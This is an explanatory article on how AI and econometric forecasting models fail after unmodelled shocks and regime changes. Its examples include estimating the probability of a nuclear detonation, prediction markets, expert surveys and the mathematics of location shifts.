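# How AI forecasts hold up under unmodelled shocks, from nuclear detonations to other regime changes

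## What is an unmodelled shock?

An unmodelled shock is an abrupt event whose cause or effects a forecasting model does not represent. Forecasting systems, from economists' equations to neural networks, estimate how the world behaves from past records, so such an event can turn a good forecast into a bad one within a day. In 1947 the American economist Lawrence Klein asked whether an econometrician forecasting employment for a period that would include a war would "merely substitute into his equations of peacetime behavior patterns". The equations would still produce a forecast, but it would not account for governments drafting workers, rationing goods and directing factories, because nothing in the peacetime data reflects those measures.

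When Klein wrote, American economists had just misforecast the opposite transition. In *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*, Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947) set out a projection that Hagen's office in the US government prepared immediately after Japan's surrender in August 1945. Its equations for everyday consumer spending were based on 1929–40. The version they thought most probable had 8.1 million Americans out of work in early 1946, but the actual figure was 2.7 million. Some of the gap is a matter of definition, because Hagen was trying to measure slack in the economy, which would have been higher than the official count. A shock can be unmodelled even when everybody sees it coming. Everyone knew the war was ending, and the projection included the collapse in military spending, but it missed how people would behave. Many demobilised soldiers rested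 before looking for work. Manufacturers kept staff on while they converted their factories, probably in part because the tax rules of 1945 made wages very cheap for them. Households spent more of their income on food than the old equations allowed.

### What a forecasting model learns

AI forecasters come in three main kinds, and each learns from different material. A numerical time-series model learns from windows of past data. In the set-up that *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) describes, each window pairs a stretch of values with the values that came next, and training adjusts the model until its continuation of the first part comes close to the second. The model's resulting rule for continuing a series depends on the training distribution, meaning which situations the windows contained and how often. A time-series foundation model is a large model of this kind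 that its developers pretrain on many unrelated series, then apply to new ones with little or no further training.

Learned simulators predict the next state of a whole system. The best known are AI weather models such as GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, which *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compares on 178 tropical cyclones. These models take in the state of the global atmosphere and predict its state some hours later. Feeding the output back in extends the forecast. The step is usually six or twelve hours, and the training data are usually a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015 (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, 2025). The models learn to predict each step from that record instead of solving the equations of motion.

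A language-model forecaster is a large language model, usually with search and other tools, that gives probabilities for questions about future events. Unlike the other two kinds, it is trained mostly on text, which includes descriptions of events that have happened only once or that people have only imagined. But training on descriptions of an event doesn't ensure that the model can estimate how likely the event is or predict what would follow.

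AI forecasts depend on the future resembling the training data in the ways that matter. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) measured what happens as this assumption fails. They trained neural networks on dated material, including American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, and tested each network on later years. Performance tended to fall as the gap between the training and test years grew. The networks that were most accurate within the training period also declined fastest, because the features that made them accurate were often the ones that changed most over time. The usual check, which tests a network on data held back from the training period, does not detect this decline.

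### Bad luck and changed odds

A forecast can miss because of an unlucky draw or because the odds have changed. The econometricians Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, call the ordinary randomness of a known distribution intrinsic unpredictability. Past information does not help predict it, because the distribution of the next outcome is the same with or without that information. Extrinsic unpredictability arises when the distribution changes between time t and time t+1 in a way nobody could have anticipated.

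An Oxford Martin School article co-written by Hendry explains the difference with dice. With fair dice, three sixes in a row should turn up about once in 216 attempts, and ten in a row about once in 60 million. Ten in a row is far rarer, but a player can still calculate its probability beforehand. If a cheat has hidden a magnet that favours sixes, every probability the player has calculated is wrong, and the player may take a long time to find out.

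A rare outcome can be told apart from a change in the average by the outcomes that follow it. Under any fixed distribution with a finite variance, the chance of an outcome ten or more standard deviations from the average is at most 1 in 100, so the chance of two in a row is at most 1 in 10,000 if they are independent. (Both chances are far smaller for a bell curve.) After the average changes, outcomes keep landing near the new level. Hendry and Mizon point out that the first of these looks like a freak outcome, and only the later ones reveal the change. A forecaster who treats each miss as separate bad luck will keep missing in the same direction.

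### What can change

We can be more exact about which part of the distribution has moved by separating a model's inputs, X, from what it predicts, Y. At a road junction, X might be the number of vehicles waiting in each lane and Y the traffic over the next few minutes. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) uses traffic signals at such junctions to illustrate two kinds of change.

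New inputs, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relationship between input and outcome, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, traffic grows and the lanes fill in patterns absent from the training data. A model that had learned the true relationship across the whole range of inputs would still predict well, but one that had fitted only the part it saw may not. Its inputs are then out-of-distribution, meaning they differ from the training distribution in a way that affects the output.

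Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. For example, the same queue at the same junction is now followed by different traffic over the next few minutes, perhaps because drivers have started using another route. This is harder to detect because the inputs can look normal while the forecasts are wrong.

A change in the average shows up in P(Y). If a new bypass permanently takes away a third of a road's traffic, for example, the flow settles around a lower level. Economists call an abrupt change like this a location shift, and a later section covers the mathematics of why it does so much damage to forecasts. In a VoxEU column, Hendry and Mizon find several location shifts in British unemployment between 1860 and 2011. Unemployment was much higher between the world wars than before 1914, historically low from the Second World War until 1979,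 and higher and more persistent after that. An average can move because the inputs changed, because their relationship to the outcome changed, or both. Holzinger and Colletti note that the different kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

An unmodelled shock is also abrupt. *CaDrift* (2026) distinguishes abrupt drift, which happens in a single time step, from gradual drift, in which old and new conditions alternate for a while, and incremental drift, in which conditions change slightly at every step. Periodic retraining can often keep up with slow change. A shock causes a regime change if it leaves a lasting change in the process that generates the data. The structural break is the moment when the old relationships stop holding.

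### Gray swans and black swans

A gray swan is an event that is known to be possible but is absent, or nearly absent, from the record. The term has a precise use in weather research, where Sun and colleagues credit it to Lin and Emanuel: a rare event that physics allows and that nobody has observed. It is even possible to manufacture one. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, that would make it turn west like Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They found a storm on a Sandy-like track with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. (The lower the pressure, the stronger the storm.)

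Writers use "black swan" less consistently. Hendry and Mizon mean a rare, extreme draw from a fat-tailed distribution, where extreme values are much more likely than under a bell curve. Taleb, who made the term famous, uses it in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) to mean an event with large consequences that falls outside what a person can expect and model. By his definitions, Hendry and Mizon's extreme draw is closer to a gray swan for someone using the right distribution, but is a black swan for someone relying on a bell curve.

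Taleb stresses that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. In his example, the day of slaughter is a black swan to the turkey but not to the butcher. The same applies to forecasting systems. A nuclear detonation is a gray swan to an emergency planner, and a language model trained on text about Hiroshima has at least some information about such an event. A network trained on hourly electricity demand has no variable that could represent it.

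### Why a nuclear detonation is a demanding case

In most shocks, forecasters still have precedents, working communications or time to update their forecasts. Hurricanes have happened before, a recession usually leaves the telephones working, and a pandemic takes weeks to spread. A nuclear detonation could remove all three advantages at once.

Nuclear weapons have exploded over inhabited cities twice, in August 1945, and neither case is much help in predicting how an economy with derivatives markets and mobile phones would react. Physicists learned a great deal about blast and fallout from later tests, but economists learned almost nothing. The data may also show no build-up before a detonation. An attack by a state might follow weeks of visible crisis, but FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation* (2021), which the US disaster agency wrote for local emergency planners,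 also covers detonations without warning. A smuggled bomb could have no effect on oil prices or hospital admissions until it exploded.

A nuclear detonation would change many things at once. *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (2006), by Charles Meade and Roger Molander of RAND, describes a scenario in which a 10-kiloton bomb explodes inside a shipping container at the Port of Long Beach, California. Sixty thousand people might die immediately or soon afterwards, and six million might try to leave the Los Angeles region. The area would lose refineries that supply a third of the gasoline west of the Rocky Mountains, and the country would lose two adjoining ports that handle 30% of its shipping imports. Some of the largest insurers might go bankrupt, many Southern Californian mortgages might default, and investors might fail to meet their obligations on futures contracts.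 Meade and Molander estimated the early costs at more than $1 trillion, compared with $50–100 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001.

These figures come from a scenario and from decision games with officials and executives, so they are not forecasts, and Meade and Molander acknowledge the lack of historical data. The exercise does show how many separate series depend on the same few things. An organisation with separate models for fuel, freight and credit normally benefits because they seldom fail on the same day, but in this scenario they probably would.

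Much of the outcome would also depend on decisions not yet made. In the RAND scenario, national-security officials would probably want every American port closed, since nothing else would rule out a second bomb, while businesses would press to keep them open. Freight volumes for months afterwards would depend on which side prevailed, and that can't be predicted from past freight volumes.

Finally, the data might stop. FEMA opens its guidance with a fictional account of a detonation. In it, landlines and mobile phones fail near the blast, the internet becomes too unstable for the city's online systems, and staff type radio reports into offline spreadsheets. Three hours in, they have no information from within half a mile of the city centre. An hour later, the state and federal teams still have almost nothing from the city except what those staff collected by hand. The places that send no data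 are the ones with the most damage, so a forecasting system that fills gaps with recent values, as many do, would record them as normal.

### Predicting, noticing, adapting

Forecasting when such shocks are possible involves three tasks: estimating the probability of a shock beforehand, detecting that conditions have changed, and adapting the forecasts afterwards. A system can do one of these well and another very badly.

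A nuclear explosion would be hard to miss, but working out which relationships had changed would not be easy. Even a simple change can take a while to detect. In their VoxEU column, Hendry and Mizon imagine someone swapping a fair coin for one that lands heads 60% of the time. A standard statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 150 tosses to detect the swap 80% of the time. They also simulated a small economy and found that quite different changes to its equations produced nearly the same V-shaped slump, so people living through it could not have told which change had occurred until long afterwards.

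Adapting to a shock can work even when predicting it has failed completely. In March 2009 Hendry was teaching a course at the Bank of Japan when news came that Japanese exports had fallen 40% in a year, which the bank's forecasts had missed badly. Asked about the following month, Hendry proposed another 40% fall. The audience expected a return towards the average, but exports kept falling, to 70% below the year before, and only then recovered. Hendry's method dropped the assumption that the old average still applied, which required no special insight into the financial crisis.

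Probability forecasts need a different measure, because a probability is seldom plainly right or wrong. One test is calibration, which means that about 10% of the events a forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Another is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome over many questions, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

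Both measures need many resolved questions, and they are of little use for judging forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. That tenfold difference should matter a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on shelters, but their expected Brier scores for the year are almost the same, at 0.00990 and 0.00998. In 99 years out of 100, the catastrophe does not happen and the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten gets the better score.

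## Can the probability of a nuclear detonation be forecast?

The probability of a nuclear detonation can be forecast only within wide limits. Eighty years without nuclear war make it hard to defend an annual probability of wartime use above about 4%, but that record does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Specialists' estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and the probability also depends on the kind of detonation a question covers.

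### Counting the quiet years

A forecaster with no theory of how nuclear wars start can begin with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a chosen class of comparable cases. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in any of the 80 calendar years from 1946 to 2025. Dividing zero by 80 gives an annual risk of zero, which is not credible, so statisticians add a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data about which probabilities are plausible.

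Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every annual probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s events in n years, it puts the chance of an event next year at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 80 years, that is 1/82, or about 1.2%. The Jeffreys prior gives more weight to probabilities close to 0 or 100%, and its formula, (s + ½)/(n + 1), gives about 0.6%. Both estimates use the same data, so the twofold difference comes entirely from the prior.

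Setting an upper limit on the annual risk does not require a prior. If the risk is p every year and the years are independent, the chance of 80 quiet years is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is about 3.7%. If the average risk was higher than that, the chance of 80 quiet years was less than 1 in 20. There is no matching lower limit, because an annual risk of one in a million is also consistent with 80 quiet years.

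Small differences in the annual figure grow over longer periods. Laplace's rule implies about a 20% chance of at least one wartime use in the next 20 years, and the Jeffreys prior about 10%. Both calculations assume the same underlying annual risk in 1962 and 1994, although the number of nuclear states, their arsenals and their relations changed a great deal between those years.

### Which events to count

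The choice of comparable cases matters more than the choice of prior. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 forecasters estimated the risk of global catastrophes. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes how they argued over the nuclear base rate. Many used zero, because neither Hiroshima nor Nagasaki met the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Others counted hostile uses and got one or two in 77 years, depending on whether they counted the two bombings separately. Some excluded the Second World War as exceptional. One team reported that these choices changed the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

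Adding 1945 to the count above gives one year with wartime use out of 81, and Laplace's rule then gives 2.4%, twice the earlier figure. But there is a good reason to leave 1945 out. As the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes, Japan did not know that nuclear weapons existed, so the United States could not have coerced it by threatening to use them. In every later crisis, the countries involved have known that these weapons exist.

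No weapon is known to have produced an accidental nuclear explosion, so accidents do not change the count, but near misses do affect the estimated risk. Some of the tournament's forecasters listed incidents such as the Cuban missile crisis and estimated the chance that each could have ended in war. If there were ten near misses in 80 years, a one-in-ten chance of detonation in each would imply an average risk of about 1.25% a year, while a one-in-a-hundred chance would imply about 0.125%. Forecasters cannot tell from the record which chance is right, and some near misses may still be classified.

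The probability of a nuclear detonation depends most on whether tests count. Lendon (2026), in *Good news*, reports 2,055 nuclear tests since 1945, the last in North Korea on September 3, 2017. North Korea was the only country known to have tested between 1999 and 2025, and it did so in five of those 27 years. Laplace's rule then gives a 21% chance of a test in the next year. Starting the count in 2018, the year after the last test, gives 10%.

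Even that count is disputed. In February 2026 the US government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on June 22, 2020 (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). The organisation that monitors the test-ban treaty said its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. The sensors can detect explosions down to roughly 500 tonnes of TNT, so they could have missed a smaller one. If the accusation is true, the figure for a count starting in 2018 rises from 10% to 20%.

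### The Polymarket contract

In March 2026 a large audience saw a similar number, which appeared to be the chance of nuclear war. Polymarket is a prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. Its traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 22 cents as a 22% chance. It had been taking bets on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate by March 31, by June 30 or by the end of 2026. On March 3, three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket posted on X that its traders saw a 22% chance of a detonation that year. It later deleted the post, and by the morning of March 4 it had withdrawn the market.

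The attack on Iran had sharply increased betting. According to Futurism, traders bet only $10,000 on the Friday before the attack and almost $244,000 on the Tuesday after, which took the total above $830,000. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* put the total close to $1 million. However, little of this money contributed to the 22% figure. The data site Struct has a separate page for each date. *Nuclear weapon detonation by March 31* shows about $761,000 in trading, while *Nuclear weapon detonation by December 31* shows about $139,000 from 365 traders.

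The contract's terms explain much of its price. It paid out for any nuclear detonation on Earth or in space, including tests and accidents, but not for a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. A test looked unusually likely at the time because Trump had promised in October 2025 to resume American testing and Putin had told the Russian military to prepare for its own. On February 17, two weeks before the price made news, a US official repeated that American tests would resume at a time of Trump's choosing, according to the Slovenian report *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026).

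Forecasters who separated nuclear tests from attacks gave the two very different probabilities. In Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of experienced forecasters put the chance of a Russian test in 2022 at about 7%, higher than the chance they gave a detonation that killed anyone. They put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 0.35%. Manifold's *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026*, a small play-money market that excluded tests and accidents, stood at 5% in April 2026 and 2% in May.

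The price was also only a loose measure of what traders believed. Someone who thought the true chance was 5% could have bought "no" for 78 cents and expected to make about 22% in ten months. In a busy market, enough of these buyers would push the price down, but this one had been busy for only a few days. Traders who bet on a nuclear attack might also be unable to collect their winnings if one happened.

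The objections at the time were mostly about incentives. David Sirota, the founder of Lever News, wrote that Polymarket had created a market that would "monetize a nuclear attack" while people already suspected government insiders of betting on military decisions. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* reports that other users feared the bets could influence those decisions. The suspicion had some basis, since Israeli authorities had arrested reservists and other citizens that February for using classified information to bet on air strikes. Insider trading can make a price more accurate, but a trader with power over the outcome can also bring about the event they bet on.

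An earlier version of the bet ended in 2025 without a detonation, and the 2026 version may have been on course to do the same. *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026) reports that in mid-November Russia's envoy to the International Atomic Energy Agency was still discussing renewed testing as a future possibility. A year without a detonation would be only weak evidence against the 22% estimate, favouring an estimate of 5% over it by 0.95 to 0.78, or about 1.2 to 1.

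### Estimates from experts and superforecasters

Structured surveys avoid some of these problems by asking precise questions of people with no stake in the event. The largest so far is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It surveyed 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The median participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

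The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters, and 10% among 401 members of the public. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Those with high estimates cited wars involving nuclear powers and the decline of arms control, while those with low estimates cited the long success of deterrence. Some of the latter also doubted that anything short of an extensive attack on cities could kill so many people.

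The survey also covered smaller events before 2030, split by cause. A deliberate detonation is one that leaders order with an accurate picture of the situation. An inadvertent one happens when leaders wrongly believe they are under attack and strike back. The median expert put the probability of a deliberate detonation at 1%, an inadvertent one at 1.3% and an accidental explosion at 1%. Superforecasters gave 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%, respectively.

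The table compares these answers with earlier ones by spreading each probability evenly over its period.

| Event | Who estimated it | Median | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime use by 2047 | 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | 29% | 0.7% |
| Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 security experts, 2005 | 20% | 2.2% |
| One weapon kills over 1,000 people by the end of 2030 | 37 superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 0.5% |
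| The same | 4 nuclear experts, 2022 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Deliberate detonation, other than a test, before 2030 | 110 experts, 2024 | 1% | 0.2% |
| The same | 39 superforecasters, 2024 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Over 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts, 2024 | 5% | 0.25% |
| The same | 41 superforecasters, 2024 | 1% | 0.05% |

Most of these rates are below the 1.2% from Laplace's rule, which is reasonable for the narrower events. The superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In 2022 they put the chance of a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at about 0.5% a year. In 2024 their medians for all three kinds of detonation added up to about 0.1% a year, even though these included detonations that would kill nobody. Different people took part, and the 2022 tournament ran during the first months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, so mood may explain part of the gap.

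The experts' 2024 medians are also hard to reconcile with each other. The median expert said that a deliberate detonation before 2030 would make a catastrophe by 2045 four times as likely, raising the risk from 5% to 20%. If only about one detonation in five leads to catastrophe, a 5% risk of catastrophe requires roughly a 25% risk of detonation by 2045. The experts' short-term answers imply about half that. Medians from different questions need not be consistent, so this doesn't show that any one expert made a mistake. However, 50 of the 151 participants gave at least one answer so inconsistent that Williams and colleagues dropped it.

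Disagreement grows when people estimate the steps towards a war one by one. At three Carnegie Endowment workshops in 2024, 36 experts considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate from one threshold to the next, ending with a nuclear strike on an American state. For one China scenario, the resulting probabilities of such a strike differed by 20 orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, all-out nuclear war would be expected after about 11 seconds by one participant's estimates, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

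Much of the gap between estimates comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance arrives at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% arrives at 1 in 10 billion. Participants' subject expertise made no difference to how likely they thought escalation was.

AI forecasters have no separate evidence to draw on. A numerical model's training data includes, at most, the nuclear attacks of 1945, and a language model is trained on histories and surveys that human forecasters can also read. Tests of how language models behave in a nuclear crisis do not provide the missing evidence, because a model's tendency to escalate in a simulation is not an estimate of what governments will do. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), one such test, evaluates the tendencies of leading models in scenarios about escalation and arms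 control.

### Why track records cannot settle it

The usual way to choose between forecasters who disagree is to compare their track records. But Brier scores barely separate a forecast of 0.1% from a correct one of 1%. Forecasting q when the true probability is p worsens the expected score by (p − q)², which is 0.000081 in this case. Forecasting 60% when the true probability is 50% worsens it by 0.01, more than 120 times as much, so errors on everyday questions would outweigh a tenfold error about nuclear war in a forecaster's overall score.

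A quiet year has a probability of 0.999 if the annual risk of a detonation is 0.1% and 0.990 if it is 1%, so each quiet year favours the lower figure by a factor of about 1.009. At that rate, it would take about 330 quiet years to favour 0.1% by 20 to 1. The 80 years since 1945 favour it by only about 2 to 1, though they favour 1% over 5% by about 27 to 1. A single detonation would favour 1% over 0.1% by 10 to 1, which would more than cancel the evidence for 0.1% from those 80 years.

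A different scoring rule helps less than it might seem to. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so the penalty is severe when something given a tiny probability occurs. If the true risk is 1% a year, a forecaster who says 0.1% scores about 0.014 a year worse on average than one who says 1%. But that gap comes entirely from the year of a detonation. Until then, the forecaster who says 0.1% scores slightly better every year.

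Forecasts can also change what they predict. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, cited by Carnegie, an American intelligence assessment in autumn 2022 put a 50% chance on Putin ordering the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This conditional forecast, which assumed the encirclement had happened, reportedly prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against using the weapons. The encirclement never happened, so nobody can score the forecast. Even if it had, the warnings might have changed the odds. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue more generally in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that accuracy stops being a fair test once people have acted on a forecast.

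Pooling forecasts of many different rare events is a partial remedy. If a forecaster gives each of 500 independent events a 1% chance, about five should happen. If the true rate is 0.1%, probably one or none will. An AI system could build up such a record much faster than a person. But a good record on coups and volcanic eruptions is evidence about forecasts of nuclear war only if the skill carries over, and that can't be tested on nuclear war itself.

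### Taleb and Tetlock

Taleb has long argued about these limits with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led the research that identified superforecasters and co-wrote the 2024 survey. Taleb's main objection is that a probability leaves out the size of the loss. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), he describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall, because a fall, though unlikely, could be enormous. The trader's bet is consistent with the forecast, but a manager who knew only the forecast would misjudge the firm's position.

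The gap is widest under fat tails. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than K is proportional to K^−α, where a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average loss among events beyond K is then K × α/(α − 1). This is twice the threshold when α = 2 and almost eight times the threshold when α = 1.15, a value Taleb uses as an example. If nuclear wars followed this pattern, those that killed more than 10 million people would kill 20 million on average in the first case and about 77 million in the second. When α is 1 or below, the average is infinite in theory, although the world's population limits it in practice. Taleb and colleagues place pandemics and wars in this range. Two bombings are far too few to estimate α for nuclear weapons.

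Taleb and colleagues therefore dismiss forecasting tournaments as a way to assess such risks, calling them a "masquerade". For dangers that can multiply through a whole system, they want evidence that an activity is harmless before it goes ahead. They regard uncertainty as a reason for more caution, just as a passenger who doubts the pilot's skill should get off the plane without waiting for better data.

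Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. Their sponsors in US intelligence wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, about events with a 10% to 90% chance of happening. On more than 400 such questions, the superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its competitors and comparison groups. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the advantage may shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that finding out who is calibrated on the rarest ones could take centuries. But they argue that choosing precautions also requires probabilities. People can imagine a worst case for almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider, so a government that can't guard against every such scenario has to judge which are plausible enough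 to act on.

The arithmetic supports Taleb on measurement. No record that anyone could collect in a lifetime would distinguish a 0.1% annual chance of nuclear war from a 1% chance, so a point estimate such as 0.4% suggests a precision that nobody has. But the arithmetic supports Tetlock on decisions. Meade and Molander estimated an early cost of $1 trillion for one bomb in Long Beach. The expected annual loss is $10 billion if the probability is 1% a year, and $1 billion if it is 0.1%. On that cost alone, a programme that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would be worth funding only at the higher probability. Refusing to state a probability does not avoid the decision about whether to fund it. Still, a tenfold error in the estimated loss would matter just as much, and a yes-or-no question about whether a detonation will occur does nothing to reduce that error.

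Tetlock and colleagues propose that forecasters get better at telling real warnings from false ones while policymakers decide how many false alarms to tolerate. In their illustration, superforecasters who catch half of the real events raise false alarms 16% of the time, while ordinary forecasters with the same hit rate do so 31% of the time. Those rates come from questions with middling odds. If they also held for an event with a 1% annual chance, about one superforecaster alarm in 33 would be genuine, compared with one in 62 for ordinary forecasters. A superforecaster's alarm would therefore triple the estimated risk, which is useful, but officials would have to keep responding to alarms after dozens had proved false.

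Forecasters agree much more about what would lower the risk than about how large it is. In the 2024 survey, the experts' median estimate of the risk was five times the superforecasters'. Yet the median expert thought a package of six policies, including a crisis communications network for nuclear-armed states, would cut the risk by 50%, and the median superforecaster said 42%. Carnegie's workshops also produced similar rankings of which steps in escalation it would help most to prevent, even though the probability estimates varied enormously. Nobody can check these judgements against outcomes either, but a government choosing between two measures of similar cost only needs to know which one reduces the risk more.

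## Why do models that fit stable conditions fail after a break?

Models that fit stable conditions fail after a break because their forecasts still depend on averages and relationships that no longer hold. A model that described the old conditions perfectly can then miss by the same amount, in the same direction, month after month. Neural networks can also fail because training does little to determine what they predict for inputs unlike any in their training data.

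### A fall from 100 to 60

Suppose a model forecasts the monthly cargo passing through a port, in thousands of containers, and has correctly learned this rule:

y(t) = 50 + 0.5 y(t−1)

Here y(t) is this month's cargo and y(t−1) is last month's. Random disturbances that average zero also affect each month's figure. The series has an average of 100, because 50 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, and half of any gap from that average closes each month. Then a disaster elsewhere permanently reduces the port's trade, and the rule becomes:

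y(t) = 30 + 0.5 y(t−1)

The average is now 60, so this is a location shift. The model still adds 50 where the correct number is 30, so its forecast for the next month is 20 too high on average, whatever last month's cargo was. The table shows the average path down from 100 and compares the old rule with repeating last month's figure.

| Months after the break | Average outcome | Old rule's forecast | Miss | "No change" forecast | Miss |
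|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 70 | 90 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 85 | 20 | 70 | 5 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 82.5 | 20 | 65 | 2.5 |
| Eventually | 60 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0 |

The error grows the further ahead the rule forecasts. Once cargo has settled at 60, the old rule gives 80 for the next month, 90 for the month after and 95 for the month after that, approaching 100. The average miss h months ahead is 40 × (1 − 0.5^h), which approaches 40. Every month, anyone planning from these forecasts would expect a recovery to begin the next month.

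*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) shows the same pattern in the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Bank of England economists later ran one of the bank's models on that period, and its forecasts rose while output was falling sharply. Forecasts of US output from a simple equation based on its own past values did the same. Most econometric forecasting systems pull forecasts towards an average or trend, and a stronger pull causes larger errors after a break. If the pull closed only a tenth of the gap each month, next-month forecasts after the same fall from 100 to 60 would be just 4 too high.

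### Wrong models that survive and right ones that fail

In the 1990s Hendry and another econometrician, Michael Clements, developed a theory of forecasting for economies that sometimes shift abruptly. Their theory suggests that a better model would not have avoided this. A wrong model need not fail while conditions are stable, but even an exact model of the old conditions fails after a location shift.

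A forecaster at the port who hasn't noticed that last month's cargo matters might always predict 100. In stable conditions, this forecaster's typical (root-mean-square) error is about 15% larger than the correct rule's, but the errors average zero and their typical size stays in line with the forecaster's record. Similarly, when a model leaves out a relevant variable, its constant absorbs the variable's average influence, so the forecasts become less precise but not biased.

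The old rule in the table had no such faults. It was exactly right until the break, so no test on earlier data could have exposed a problem, but afterwards it was 20 too high every month. The "no change" forecast contains no theory of port traffic, and in stable conditions its typical error is about 15% larger than the correct rule's. Yet four months after the break it is far more accurate than the old rule. Intercept correction and other repairs use the same advantage.

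Other kinds of break do less harm. Suppose the port's rule had changed to y(t) = 20 + 0.8 y(t−1). Both numbers are different, but the average is still 100. The old rule's errors would still average zero, and their typical size would grow by only about 12%. A location shift is so damaging because the errors no longer cancel out.

### When expectations stop adding up

A location shift also breaks the law of iterated expectations, which economists use to reason about the future. Under this law, today's best guess of tomorrow's forecast is today's forecast. A forecaster who expects to lower a forecast tomorrow should lower it today, so revisions should average zero.

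Before the break at the port, the old rule's forecast for month 4 is 100. It falls to 97.5 after month 1, 92.5 after month 2 and 82.5 after month 3, and the outcome is 62.5. Each drop, including the last one to the outcome, is twice as large as the one before.

Hendry's proof of the law shows where it goes wrong. In symbols, with T as the present month, the law is:

E[ E[y(T+1) | y(T)] ] = E[y(T+1)]

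The proof takes the forecast that would follow each possible value of y(T), weights it by the probability of that value, and adds up the results. This gives the average of y(T+1) under today's distribution. The last step replaces today's distribution with the one that will generate y(T+1), which is valid only if the two distributions are the same. At the port, the left side is 100 and the right side, one month after the break, is 80.

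In their VoxEU column, Hendry and Mizon recommend labelling every expectation with its probability distribution, as well as the date and the information used. Standard notation leaves out the distribution, which hides the assumption that it stays the same.

This problem matters most for dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which many central banks use to represent how households and firms plan ahead. In these models, spending today depends on expected income, which depends on expectations about later periods. Economists connect expectations across periods using the law of iterated expectations. In *On the Mathematical Basis of Inter-temporal Optimization*, Hendry and Mizon (2010) argue that unanticipated breaks remove the justification for using the law this way. In the column, they compare such a model to "a fire station automatically burning down at every outbreak of a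 fire".

A defender of these models objects in a blog post, *[nerdy] Reply to Hendry and Mizon*, that the criticism applies to versions with fixed parameters and variances, and that lay readers might wrongly conclude that the whole approach has collapsed. Versions whose parameters change over time do exist, and *Estimating time-varying DSGE models using minimum distance methods* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and colleagues, 2015) develops one way to estimate them.

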